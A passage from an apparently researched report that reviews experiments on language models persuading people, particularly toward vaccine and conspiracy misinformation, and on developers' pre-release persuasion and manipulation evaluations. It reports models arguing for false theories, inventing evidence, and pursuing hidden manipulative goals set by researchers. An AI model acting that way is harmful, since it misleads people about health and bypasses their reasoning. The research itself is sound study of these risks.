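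The second experiment repeated the first with the ordinary GPT-4o and 814 new participants. The model still argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. OpenAI's safeguards at the time therefore made little or no difference.

### An instruction to be truthful

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. With this instruction, it raised belief by only 4.55 points when arguing for the theory (95% interval 2.5 to 6.6), but still lowered it by 11.0 points when arguing against it.

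The rise was smaller because GPT-4o sometimes failed to argue for the theory and because its arguments were weaker when it did. It failed in 15% of the conversations in which it had to argue for the theory, often arguing against it instead, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. For the overall average to be 4.55, belief must have risen by about 8 points in the other 85%, a third less than without the instruction. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model did not comply, but by this calculation weaker arguments account for about half of it.

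GPT-4o could also mislead people without saying anything false, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, much as the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death did. An automated fact-check rated 23% of its claims in favour of the theories as false in the second experiment and 6% in the third, and most of its claims were accurate in both. An instruction to avoid false statements would therefore not stop a model from producing accurate but misleading vaccine-sceptical content.

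This experiment is weaker evidence than the other three. Costello and colleagues did not preregister it, and they compared its participants with those of the earlier experiments instead of randomly assigning people to the truthful version. The new participants were also 11 years younger on average, although age did not reliably predict how far people's beliefs moved. A truthfulness instruction would not prevent deliberate misuse, because anyone who sets up a model to spread misinformation will leave it out. Developers would have to build the same restriction into the model.

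### Four newer models

The fourth experiment suggests that a developer can do this. Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, whose instructions allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models had to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Average change in belief | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
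|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | up 23.2 points | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | up 20.9 points | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | up 16.1 points | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | down 14.0 points | 4% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused to take part in another 16%, so people believed the theory less afterward. Among the three models that usually complied, Claude raised belief the most and had the smallest share of false claims, while Gemini raised it the least and had the largest share. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result doesn't suggest that a model must make false claims often to mislead people.

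Claude and Gemini complied far more often here than in the tests by Modi and colleagues, where neither produced any health disinformation when asked directly. The topics differed, and Costello and colleagues set up the models themselves, while Modi's team typed requests into consumer chatbots. A model that refuses to write a false article about vaccines might therefore still argue for the same false claims in a conversation that someone else has set up.

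The three compliant models also raised belief more than GPT-4o had. They may be more persuasive, but their conversations were about twice as long, and the researchers recruited the participants separately.

### Sharing and correction

In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published the posts. After the models had argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by only about 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. After Gemini had argued for it, that share rose by 4 points.

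Beliefs had moved about as far in both directions, so something else held people back from sharing. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they post because sharing false content can damage their reputation. If so, people whom a chatbot misleads about a vaccine may not pass the claim on. But concern for their reputation may do little to stop them from declining the vaccine, because they can usually do that in private.

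After the final ratings, the researchers debriefed everyone who had talked to a model arguing for a theory. Participants first read that the AI might have used false information, then had a second conversation in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, the debriefing lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting point. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting point.

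People can therefore abandon a false belief from a conversation as quickly as they formed it. But these corrections came within minutes and with an explicit warning that the earlier conversation had been misleading. A parent who hears false claims from a chatbot might not discuss them with a doctor until weeks later, if at all.

### What this implies for vaccines

Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure because their beliefs could move in either direction. Many people already have firm views about vaccines. A parent who rates the false claim about autism 5 out of 100 could not have taken part, and might not be persuaded at all. The experiments are more informative about undecided people than the trials of human-written misinformation, which included too few of them for a clear result. However, they do not show how a whole population would respond.

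The experiments also measured belief, not intention. Most people can change their minds about whether the Moon landings were real without it affecting their lives. A parent's decision about a vaccine depends on more than one belief. In the third experiment by de Saint Laurent and colleagues, people's belief in false headlines was almost uncorrelated with their intention to get vaccinated.

A chatbot might discourage parents from vaccinating their children by making them less sure that a vaccine is safe, even without convincing them of a conspiracy theory. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, while conversations meant to strengthen those views did not increase their confidence. If confidence in vaccines works the same way, a model may create doubt more easily than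 it removes it. But people who already held a view strongly had less room to become more confident, which could also explain the result.

Costello and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI changed their beliefs more, in both directions, but frequent users of AI changed theirs less. This makes persuasion by chatbots a slightly less likely explanation for the KFF survey's finding that people who used AI for health information every week were more likely to believe the autism claim.

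### Misleading people who have money at stake

Costello's experiments had no human persuaders, so they cannot show whether a model misleads people better than a person would. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions and future events, and paid them for correct answers. Most participants chatted during the quiz with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

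| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right answer | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| A paid person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Those deceived by Claude scored 15.1 percentage points lower, and those deceived by humans scored 7.8 points lower. This is direct evidence that a model can mislead people more effectively than a motivated human can, at least on questions they have no strong opinion about.

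In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, quiz takers chose the wrong answer 35% of the time when the model argued for it, compared with 28% when human persuaders did so in the first experiment. When DeepSeek argued for the right answer, it was no more persuasive than the human persuaders.

On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude's suggestions about 13 percentage points more often than a person's, but this lead shrank by roughly a point with each further question. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had seen through one of these attempts and stayed confident in the right answer, they followed Claude's suggestions 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Seeing through a human persuader did not change how often they followed that person's suggestions afterwards.

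A chatbot that repeatedly makes false claims about vaccines might lose its users' trust in the same way, but only if they notice the errors. Quiz takers already knew some of the answers, whereas few parents can judge a claim about vaccine ingredients without checking it. However, parents are free to look a claim up or ask a doctor, while Liu and colleagues banned quiz takers from searching the web.

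### Why models do well in conversation

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online participants. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against more skilled persuaders in text conversations about British policy. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, randomly chosen people raised agreement with a policy by 4.7 percentage points and professional canvassers raised it by 6.9. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points on issues they had chosen and researched. The AI models raised it by about 13 points.

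Speed seems to explain most of this lead. The models replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against AI (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). These limits also cut the number of checkable claims the models made per conversation from 37 to about 12.

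Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well. People also seemed largely unable to tell when a claim was inaccurate, since those who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to say that their partner had made things up. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had already suggested a link between factual claims and persuasion. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, models in that study moved opinions by about 8.3 points when simply told to persuade, and an emphasis on facts produced the largest improvement.

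If models are more persuasive than people in conversation mainly because they are faster, that would explain why the two were about equally persuasive in the experiments with written text. A person writing an article can spend a day collecting facts. Models would then make false articles about vaccines cheaper to produce but no more convincing, and would out-persuade people only in live conversation.

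However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. With the truthfulness instruction in Costello's third experiment, GPT-4o made nearly as many checkable claims per conversation as before (12.0 compared with 12.6, averaged over both sides of the argument), but its arguments for the theories became much less effective. Most policy questions have accurate facts on both sides, but fewer accurate facts support a false theory. Requiring accuracy may therefore weaken the model's case for a false theory, even if accuracy itself matters little to the listener.

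Liu and colleagues instead suggest that Claude succeeded in their quiz because it expressed more certainty, using words such as "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in their own data and found that the AI models used fewer such words than people did but were still more persuasive.

Newer models also appear to be more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed opinions no more than a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that they were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. But Grok 4 was nearly as effective as Claude in Costello's experiment,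 so a model's ranking on political questions may not hold for false claims.

### Persuading parents to accept the HPV vaccine

The clearest evidence on vaccines comes from a trial that used chatbots to encourage vaccination. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada who had a child aged 11 to 17 with no known HPV vaccination. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

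About a week later, the researchers randomly divided the parents into four groups. One group saw nothing, and another spent at least three minutes reading their government's web pages about the vaccine. The other two talked for at least three minutes to GPT-4o, which encouraged them to vaccinate and had been given each parent's main reason for not having done so. With one group it wrote in its usual style, often with long paragraphs and lists, and with the other it wrote at most three sentences at a time.

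| Rise in intent compared with parents who saw nothing (0–100 scale) | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health pages | 13.5 points | 6.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Chatbot, usual style | 12.1 points | 3.3 points (not significant) | 3.7 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, short replies | 8.4 points | 3.8 points | 3.0 points (not significant) |

The immediate effects correspond to d = 0.53 for the public health pages, 0.48 for the chatbot with the usual style and 0.33 for the one with short replies. Sehgal and colleagues divided by the spread that remained after allowing for parents' initial intent, which gives higher values than the method used in most of the vaccine trials described earlier. Dividing by the spread of the initial answers gives about 0.39, 0.35 and 0.25.

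A conversation can therefore change vaccination intent considerably, at least briefly and among reluctant parents, but it did no better than a government web page. This seems to conflict with the 41% advantage of conversations on political issues, and the amount of text may explain the difference. The government pages had about 590 to 680 words, while the chatbot with the usual style wrote 821 on average. The chatbot with short replies wrote 373 and had the smallest effect. Talking to a model may add little when a page contains as much information as the conversation and people read it.

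About 19% of parents in the chatbot groups dropped out before answering the main question, compared with 10% of those who saw nothing. The dropouts were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, but if the parents who left were the ones the chatbot had annoyed, its true effect would be smaller than estimated.

By 45 days, only the public health pages still had a statistically significant effect. The chatbots' effect may also have persisted, since the effect of the one with the usual style nearly reached significance, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 7.5 points. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), a news article about the trial, emphasises that parents who had read the pages reported higher intent at 45 days than those who had used a chatbot. But the gap was only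 2 to 3 points and could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the pages had a more lasting effect.

No group had significantly more vaccinations than the parents who saw nothing. This is weak evidence of no effect, because only 82 parents in the whole trial reported by day 45 that their child had been vaccinated. After adjustment for initial intent, the odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high in the usual chatbot group as in the group that saw nothing (95% interval 0.89 to 3.31), so the data are compatible with a slight fall in vaccination as well as a large rise. Many parents would also have needed more than 45 days to arrange an appointment.

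Two other trials of HPV chatbots reported better results. In a US trial led by H. G. Xu, parents who talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4 ended up with higher intent to vaccinate than parents who read a brochure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, the chatbot group spent much longer with their material than the brochure group did, and the researchers measured intent in the same session. Sehgal's team required the same minimum time in each group, which removed much of that time advantage, and followed parents for weeks.

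In a trial in Chinese schools led by Z. Hou, parents who could use a chatbot whenever they wanted for two weeks were substantially more likely than other parents to get their daughters vaccinated or book an appointment. The two weeks gave parents time to return with new questions, and counting bookings let the researchers detect an effect before the vaccination took place. But the comparison group received nothing, so a good leaflet might have worked just as well. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher on Sehgal's trial, told Penn Engineering that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test".

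It is uncertain whether a model could lower intent by as much as GPT-4o raised it. The parents in Sehgal's trial started at 27 out of 100, so they had far more room to move up than down. Most parents do vaccinate their children, so their intent has far more room to fall than to rise. They have probably also heard the case for vaccination many times, whereas a chatbot's false claims might be new to them. However, accurate evidence and official advice supported the chatbot's case in the trial, and they would not support a model arguing against the vaccine.

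### How long the effects last

The effects of political conversations fade at a similar rate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, compared with about a third of the chatbots' effect on parents after 45 days. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after a median of 10 months, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A misleading conversation would therefore most affect someone who has to decide about a vaccine within days.

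People may also act on a conversation if they can do so immediately. In another experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Donating takes one click, and a parent at a clinic who has doubts about a vaccine can refuse it just as easily.

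An effect on opinion is also a poor guide to an effect on behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that models had sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite this work as evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act.

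### Persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation about a chosen topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people use a chatbot as they liked. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

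The covert chatbot had very little effect. It argued covertly for eight weeks and shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make its users read an argument. The covert chatbot could argue its position only when someone raised the policy, so people who rarely did so saw few of its arguments. Vaccines may come up more often, especially among new parents, and someone who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe has already raised the subject. The result is therefore more reassuring about people who never ask about vaccines than about those who do.

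Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power models show in experiments has not appeared in the real world. But a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment.

Anyone spreading vaccine misinformation through conversations would also have to get people to take part. Suppose a false conversation lowered intention to vaccinate by 12 points, as much as GPT-4o's accurate one raised it. That would be eight times the 1.5-point effect that Allen, Watts and Rand found for a single piece of misinformation on Facebook, so conversations would do more harm than posts only if they reached more than one person for every eight who would see a post. People can read a headline in a second, while the political conversations in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues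 lasted a median of 14 minutes.

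## How far results on human-written misinformation carry over

Because nobody has measured how a model's false claims about vaccines affect the intention to vaccinate, predictions have to start from trials of claims that people wrote. The simplest prediction is that a model's post would have about the same effect as a person's. It depends on four premises:

1. False posts by people lower the intention to vaccinate by a known amount.
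2. Readers respond to what a post says, whoever they think wrote it.
3. Models write false posts that are about as convincing as those by people.
4. Readers today are about as open to persuasion as the participants in the trials were.

The trials support the first premise only weakly, since their results range from no effect to a drop of about 6 percentage points in intention to vaccinate. If any of the other three premises is wrong, a post written by a language model could have a larger or smaller effect than the trials suggest.

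### Labels that name AI as the author

If readers discount text that they know a model wrote, labeling it as AI-written should make it less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label.

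On average, the messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed a little under a fifth of the effect. Of the people who saw no label, 31% assumed that AI had written the message, which could hide some of the label's influence. Comparing the AI label with the human label avoids this problem, and the messages were about equally persuasive with either one.

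AI labels affect what people think of the text itself. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income. A label attributing the article to ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale and made people less interested in the policy, but did not significantly change their support for it.

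Studies of health messages have mostly collected ratings, with mixed results. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (Lim and Schmälzle, 2023), 142 young adults rated messages against vaping. AI-generated messages scored 0.13 points higher than people's tweets on a 5-point scale without source labels, but only 0.02 points higher with them. A later trial of vaping advertisements, *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, found that labels had no significant effect on ratings.

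Most of these texts were accurate or argued for a real policy, and labels might work differently on false ones. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a misleading article written by a model influenced people's reasoning regardless of whether they believed AI or a person had written it. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy* (Li and Yang, 2024) found no overall effect of labels among 800 people in China, although labels slightly increased willingness to share false posts. In another Chinese experiment, with 433 people, labels made false health posts seem more credible and accurate ones less so, perhaps because some readers see AI as objective.

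The second premise therefore holds up fairly well. Labels would do little against deliberate misinformation anyway, because the people spreading it can leave them off. Wang and colleagues also suggest that readers used to labels may assume a person wrote any unlabelled text, and trust it more.

### Warnings about AI persuasion

Unlike a label, a warning gives readers a reason to be suspicious. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a language model that tried to change their minds. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can sound confident, may have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively.

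People who read a warning changed their opinions 48% less than those who did not (95% interval 37% to 60%). In the second experiment, also telling some participants which position the model would argue for did not protect them significantly better than the general warning. Trust in AI as a whole did not fall significantly.

The true protection may be greater than 48%. The model nearly always argued against the participant's initial position, and people who give a strong answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has persuaded them. A warning can't prevent that part of the change. The protection could also be smaller than 48%, because some people who read the warning may have been reluctant to admit that the model persuaded them.

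A warning would probably not work as well against a false post about vaccines. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation*, which had 1,223 participants, an advance warning about AI lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the influence of the misleading article. Correcting the article's claims afterwards reduced its influence, and combining the warning with a correction eliminated it. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs, because political questions usually have reasonable arguments on both sides. A reader can discount a one-sided political argument without knowing any more facts, but a parent who is suspicious of a claim about a vaccine ingredient still needs facts to judge whether it is true.

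Such a warning can also help only people who know they are dealing with AI. That includes chatbot users but usually not readers of an unlabelled post.

### Tailoring text to the reader

The third premise is that models write false posts that are about as convincing as the ones people write. In the experiments with written text, the two were about equally persuasive on average. But researchers in the vaccine trials mostly chose false claims that had already spread widely, or tested headlines beforehand and kept those most likely to have an effect, so the posts they used were not typical of what people write. Unless someone picks out a model's best drafts, its posts may be weaker than the ones in the trials.

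Tailoring could have the opposite effect, since a model can easily write a different version for each reader. The evidence on how much tailoring adds to persuasion is contradictory. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, and cites an experiment in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81%. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which had far more participants, giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

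The two figures measure different things. If half of the participants would otherwise have moved towards the persuader's position, an 81% increase in the odds would raise that share to 64%, but it doesn't measure how far each person moved. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also notes that the comparison in that experiment was with human debaters, so the 81% combines the effect of personal information with the difference between a model and a person. The 0.43-point figure compares models with and without personal information, so it is the better guide to what tailoring adds.

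Other results on tailoring are also mixed. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) cites one study in which messages targeted by demographics were 70% more effective than the single best message for everyone, and another in which GPT-4's messages worked equally well with and without targeting. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, so tailoring could make a campaign less effective if it misjudges its readers.

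There is little evidence on personalised messages about vaccines. *Tailoring interventions to suit self-reported format preference does not decrease vaccine hesitancy* found that giving people whichever they preferred, statistics or personal stories, did not help. In its flu experiment, however, neither format raised the intention to vaccinate even without tailoring, so there was hardly any effect for tailoring to increase. A review, *The Effectiveness of Interventions for Increasing COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake*, describes a text-message reminder with a personal emphasis that increased vaccination in a field trial but did not increase intention in an online experiment run at the same time. Surveys of intention may therefore miss some effects of personalisation.

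Even a large benefit from tailoring would add little to the effect of a single post. If a false post lowers intention to vaccinate by 1.5 points, as in the experiment by Allen, Watts and Rand, making it 70% more effective would increase the drop to about 2.6 points. A public post also has the same wording for everyone who sees it, so a campaign that tailors its posts needs a way to deliver each version to the right readers, which a language model does not provide.

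### Attitudes to vaccines in 2026

The fourth premise is the hardest to check. When Loomba and colleagues ran their trial in September 2020, many people were still forming an opinion about COVID-19 vaccines, whereas most vaccines that parents decide about today have been in use for decades. In October 2026, KFF found that supporters of both main US parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines. *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reports that more than seven in ten Americans supported childhood vaccination in Gallup's November poll, though attitudes were less favourable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans.

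Many people have also heard the most common false claims already. In a KFF poll from June 2026, 66% of adults had heard the false claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, and 46% had heard the false claim that COVID-19 vaccines have killed more people than the virus. A post that repeats one of these claims gives many readers no new reason to refuse a vaccine.

Other results suggest that opinions are less settled. KFF (2026) reports that at least half of adults are uncertain what to believe about common vaccine myths. CIDRAP's *New US poll identifies large ‘malleable middle’ on vaccine misinformation* (2026) calls this group malleable. About half of parents wrongly believe that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children, and President Trump has called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three separate ones. A false post about spacing out vaccines would reach many readers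 who already partly agree with it.

Readers who want to check a claim also have less official help than in 2020. According to KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026), US federal policy has moved towards recommending fewer routine childhood vaccines and towards more scepticism about the safety and effectiveness of some. In February, KFF found that trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was at its lowest since the pandemic.

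None of these polls repeated the question from the 2020 trial, so any comparison is indirect. Views on established childhood vaccines are probably firmer than views on COVID-19 vaccines were in September 2020. If so, one post would have less effect on them than the trial suggests. The 2020 result may still be a reasonable guide for a new vaccine or a newly disputed schedule.

### An illustration for a single post

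As an illustration rather than a forecast, we can combine the premises into a rough estimate of how much one false post by a model lowers the intention to vaccinate. We multiply the effect of a post written by a person by the effect of a model's text relative to a person's, and by the number of people who see the post.

The estimated effect of one human-written post ranges from 0.1 to 6 percentage points, with a middle value of 1.5. The upper end is generous because the 6-point difference came from five posts and a comparison with accurate information. The estimated effect of a model-written post relative to a human-written one ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, with a middle value of 1 (no difference). Experiments with older models suggested that their messages were 0.5 to 1.25 times as effective as people's. The upper end is set at 1.5 because newer models and some tailoring may make messages more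 persuasive.

Reach varies far more. The middle value here is 200,000 views, which is about the average for links about COVID-19 vaccines in Facebook's data. The low value is 1,000 views, because those links were popular and most posts reach far fewer people. The high value is 50 million views, slightly less than the *Chicago Tribune* headline received.

With all three inputs at their middle values, average intention falls by 1.5 points among 200,000 people. This equals 3,000 lost intentions, the same total change as if 3,000 people had gone from certainly accepting the vaccine to certainly refusing it. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at their middle values.

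| Input that changes | Low value | Lost intentions | High value | Lost intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a human-written post | 0.1 points | 200 | 6 points | 12,000 |
| Relative effect of a model's text | 0.5 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 4,500 |
| Reach | 1,000 people | 15 | 50 million people | 750,000 |

Reach affects the result most. Going from the low to the high value multiplies the result by 50,000 for reach, by 60 for the effect of a human-written post, and by 3 for the relative effect of a model's text. However, if the true effect of a post is zero, it does no harm regardless of its reach.

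The calculation assumes that each view comes from a different person, who pays as much attention as a survey participant and would otherwise have seen nothing about vaccines. It also assumes that the average effect in the trials applies to these readers and this vaccine, however many people see the post, and that nobody corrects the claim, labels it or passes it on in conversation. The estimate covers only intention immediately after reading. If 27% to 55% of the change carries over to behaviour, as in the earlier worked example, 3,000 fewer people intending to vaccinate would mean about 800 to 1,650 missed vaccinations.

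These totals can include harm that would have happened without the model, so they don't measure uplift. If the same person would otherwise have written a false post with the same reach, the model adds harm only to the extent that its text is more persuasive. At a relative effect of 1, it adds none, even if 50 million people see the post. With the middle values, it adds 1,500 lost intentions at a relative effect of 1.5 and prevents 1,500 at 0.5. The relative effect has the least influence on the total, but it determines whether a single post produces any uplift. Otherwise, a model can add harm only by increasing the number of people who see misinformation.

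### Supply and attention

The main disagreement about misinformation from language models is whether easily produced text leads to more views. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) predicted that AI would make misinformation more abundant and more compelling, and cited estimates that AI could soon produce 99% or more of all information on the internet. On this view, even a very small effect per reader can matter if there are enough posts. Gallegos and colleagues point out that small effects may be meaningful across large populations, especially in elections or public health.

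Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand, not supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. False claims are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user sees few of them, and a small, very active group accounts for most of the consumption. This group is distinguished by low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not better access to false content. More supply would increase consumption only if people wanted misinformation that they could not find. Attention is also limited, so additional posts would mostly compete for the same readers.

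Suppose a campaign's posts receive 200,000 views a month, and a model lets it publish 2.4 times as many posts, the increase Wack and colleagues found at DC Weekly. If each post still gets as many views as before, monthly views rise to 480,000 and, using the same middle values, lost intentions to vaccinate rise from 3,000 to 7,200. If the campaign's audience has no more time to read, views stay at 200,000 and the model adds no harm.

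Simon, Altay and Mercier also argue that better-written misinformation would make little difference, partly because AI can improve reliable news too. They calculate that, because people see so much more reliable content, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to outweigh it. This argument is weaker for vaccines because most reliable news is about other subjects, and a more appealing article about the economy doesn't correct a false claim about measles. Misinformation can also lower vaccination without outweighing reliable news.

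The argument about attention is stronger, and the Facebook data partly support it, since flagged misinformation did little total harm there because few people saw it. But Facebook was also limiting its reach, so low demand only partly explains the small audience. If models produce many more false posts, fact-checkers may flag a smaller share of them.

The supply of misinformation may also matter more where accurate information is scarce, for instance on a new vaccine or in a language with few health websites. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. They also set aside chatbots that form relationships with people and then misinform them, which they considered speculative in 2023. Since then, experiments have shown that models can raise belief in false claims through conversation, and a fifth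 of US adults now use AI for health information every week. These people are already looking for an answer, so a false one does not have to compete for their attention as a social media post does.

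## How developers test persuasion and manipulation before release

Developers run misuse evaluations, usually before they release a model, to find out how much it would help someone who wants to cause harm. They publish many of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Most tests of persuasion and manipulation examine only what the model writes. A few also measure whether people change their minds, which is better evidence of the likely effect on vaccination.

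### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe nine experiments, with one on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each country. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting information, whereas rational persuasion relies on facts and sound arguments.

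Participants rated their opinion or preference on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the subject. About a third learned from information cards. The others exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as making them prefer one of two options. In about half of these conversations, the researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other half, they gave it the goal without any techniques and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

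The cards were also one-sided, and there was no control group that saw no material. Even if Gemini was no more persuasive than the cards, both may have changed people's minds considerably.

In the health experiments, participants thought they were trying out an AI health platform. They picked sleep, digestion or inflammation as a topic and compared two supplements that the researchers had invented. One supposedly worked better but was more likely to cause side effects. Afterwards, participants could give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of the supplement they preferred, or ask to consult a health adviser about it.

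The table shows the statistically significant differences, with the three countries combined.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing preference became stronger | Both Gemini groups more often than cards | Both Gemini groups more often than cards, most often with manipulative instructions | Goal-only group less often than cards |
| Preference switched to the favoured side | Both Gemini groups more often than cards | Both Gemini groups more often than cards | More often with manipulative instructions than in either other group |
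| Agreed to a step that cost nothing, such as signing a petition | Both Gemini groups more often than cards | No difference | No difference |
| Gave up or invested money | No difference | Both Gemini groups more often than cards | No difference |

Gemini was less effective in health than in the other two areas. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health made it stick closely to its instructions, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards were also unusually convincing, perhaps because they looked like reviews from focus groups. Similarly, in the trial of HPV chatbots, GPT-4o raised parents' intent no more than government web pages did.

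These results are only indirect evidence about vaccines. Participants had no prior opinion of the invented supplements, which should have made them easier to influence than most parents are about MMR. But choosing between two sleep remedies matters less than deciding whether to vaccinate a child, so participants may have given the advice little thought. The goal-only version of Gemini was also told not to invent misinformation, so its results do not show how much a model could influence people with false claims.

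The researchers' method of counting preference changes could hide some of the harm that matters for vaccination. They counted a preference as switched only if it crossed the middle of the scale in the direction Gemini favoured. Someone who fell from 90 to 55 therefore didn't count, even though someone who moved from 52 to 48 did. In a vaccine trial, the person who fell to 55 might be a willing parent who had become hesitant.

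Results also differed between countries, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US. Indian participants were more likely to act on their preferences about health, even though those preferences had strengthened less often. A developer could therefore misjudge a model's effects in other countries by testing it only on Americans, or its effects on behaviour by measuring only opinions.

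### Manipulative techniques and their effects

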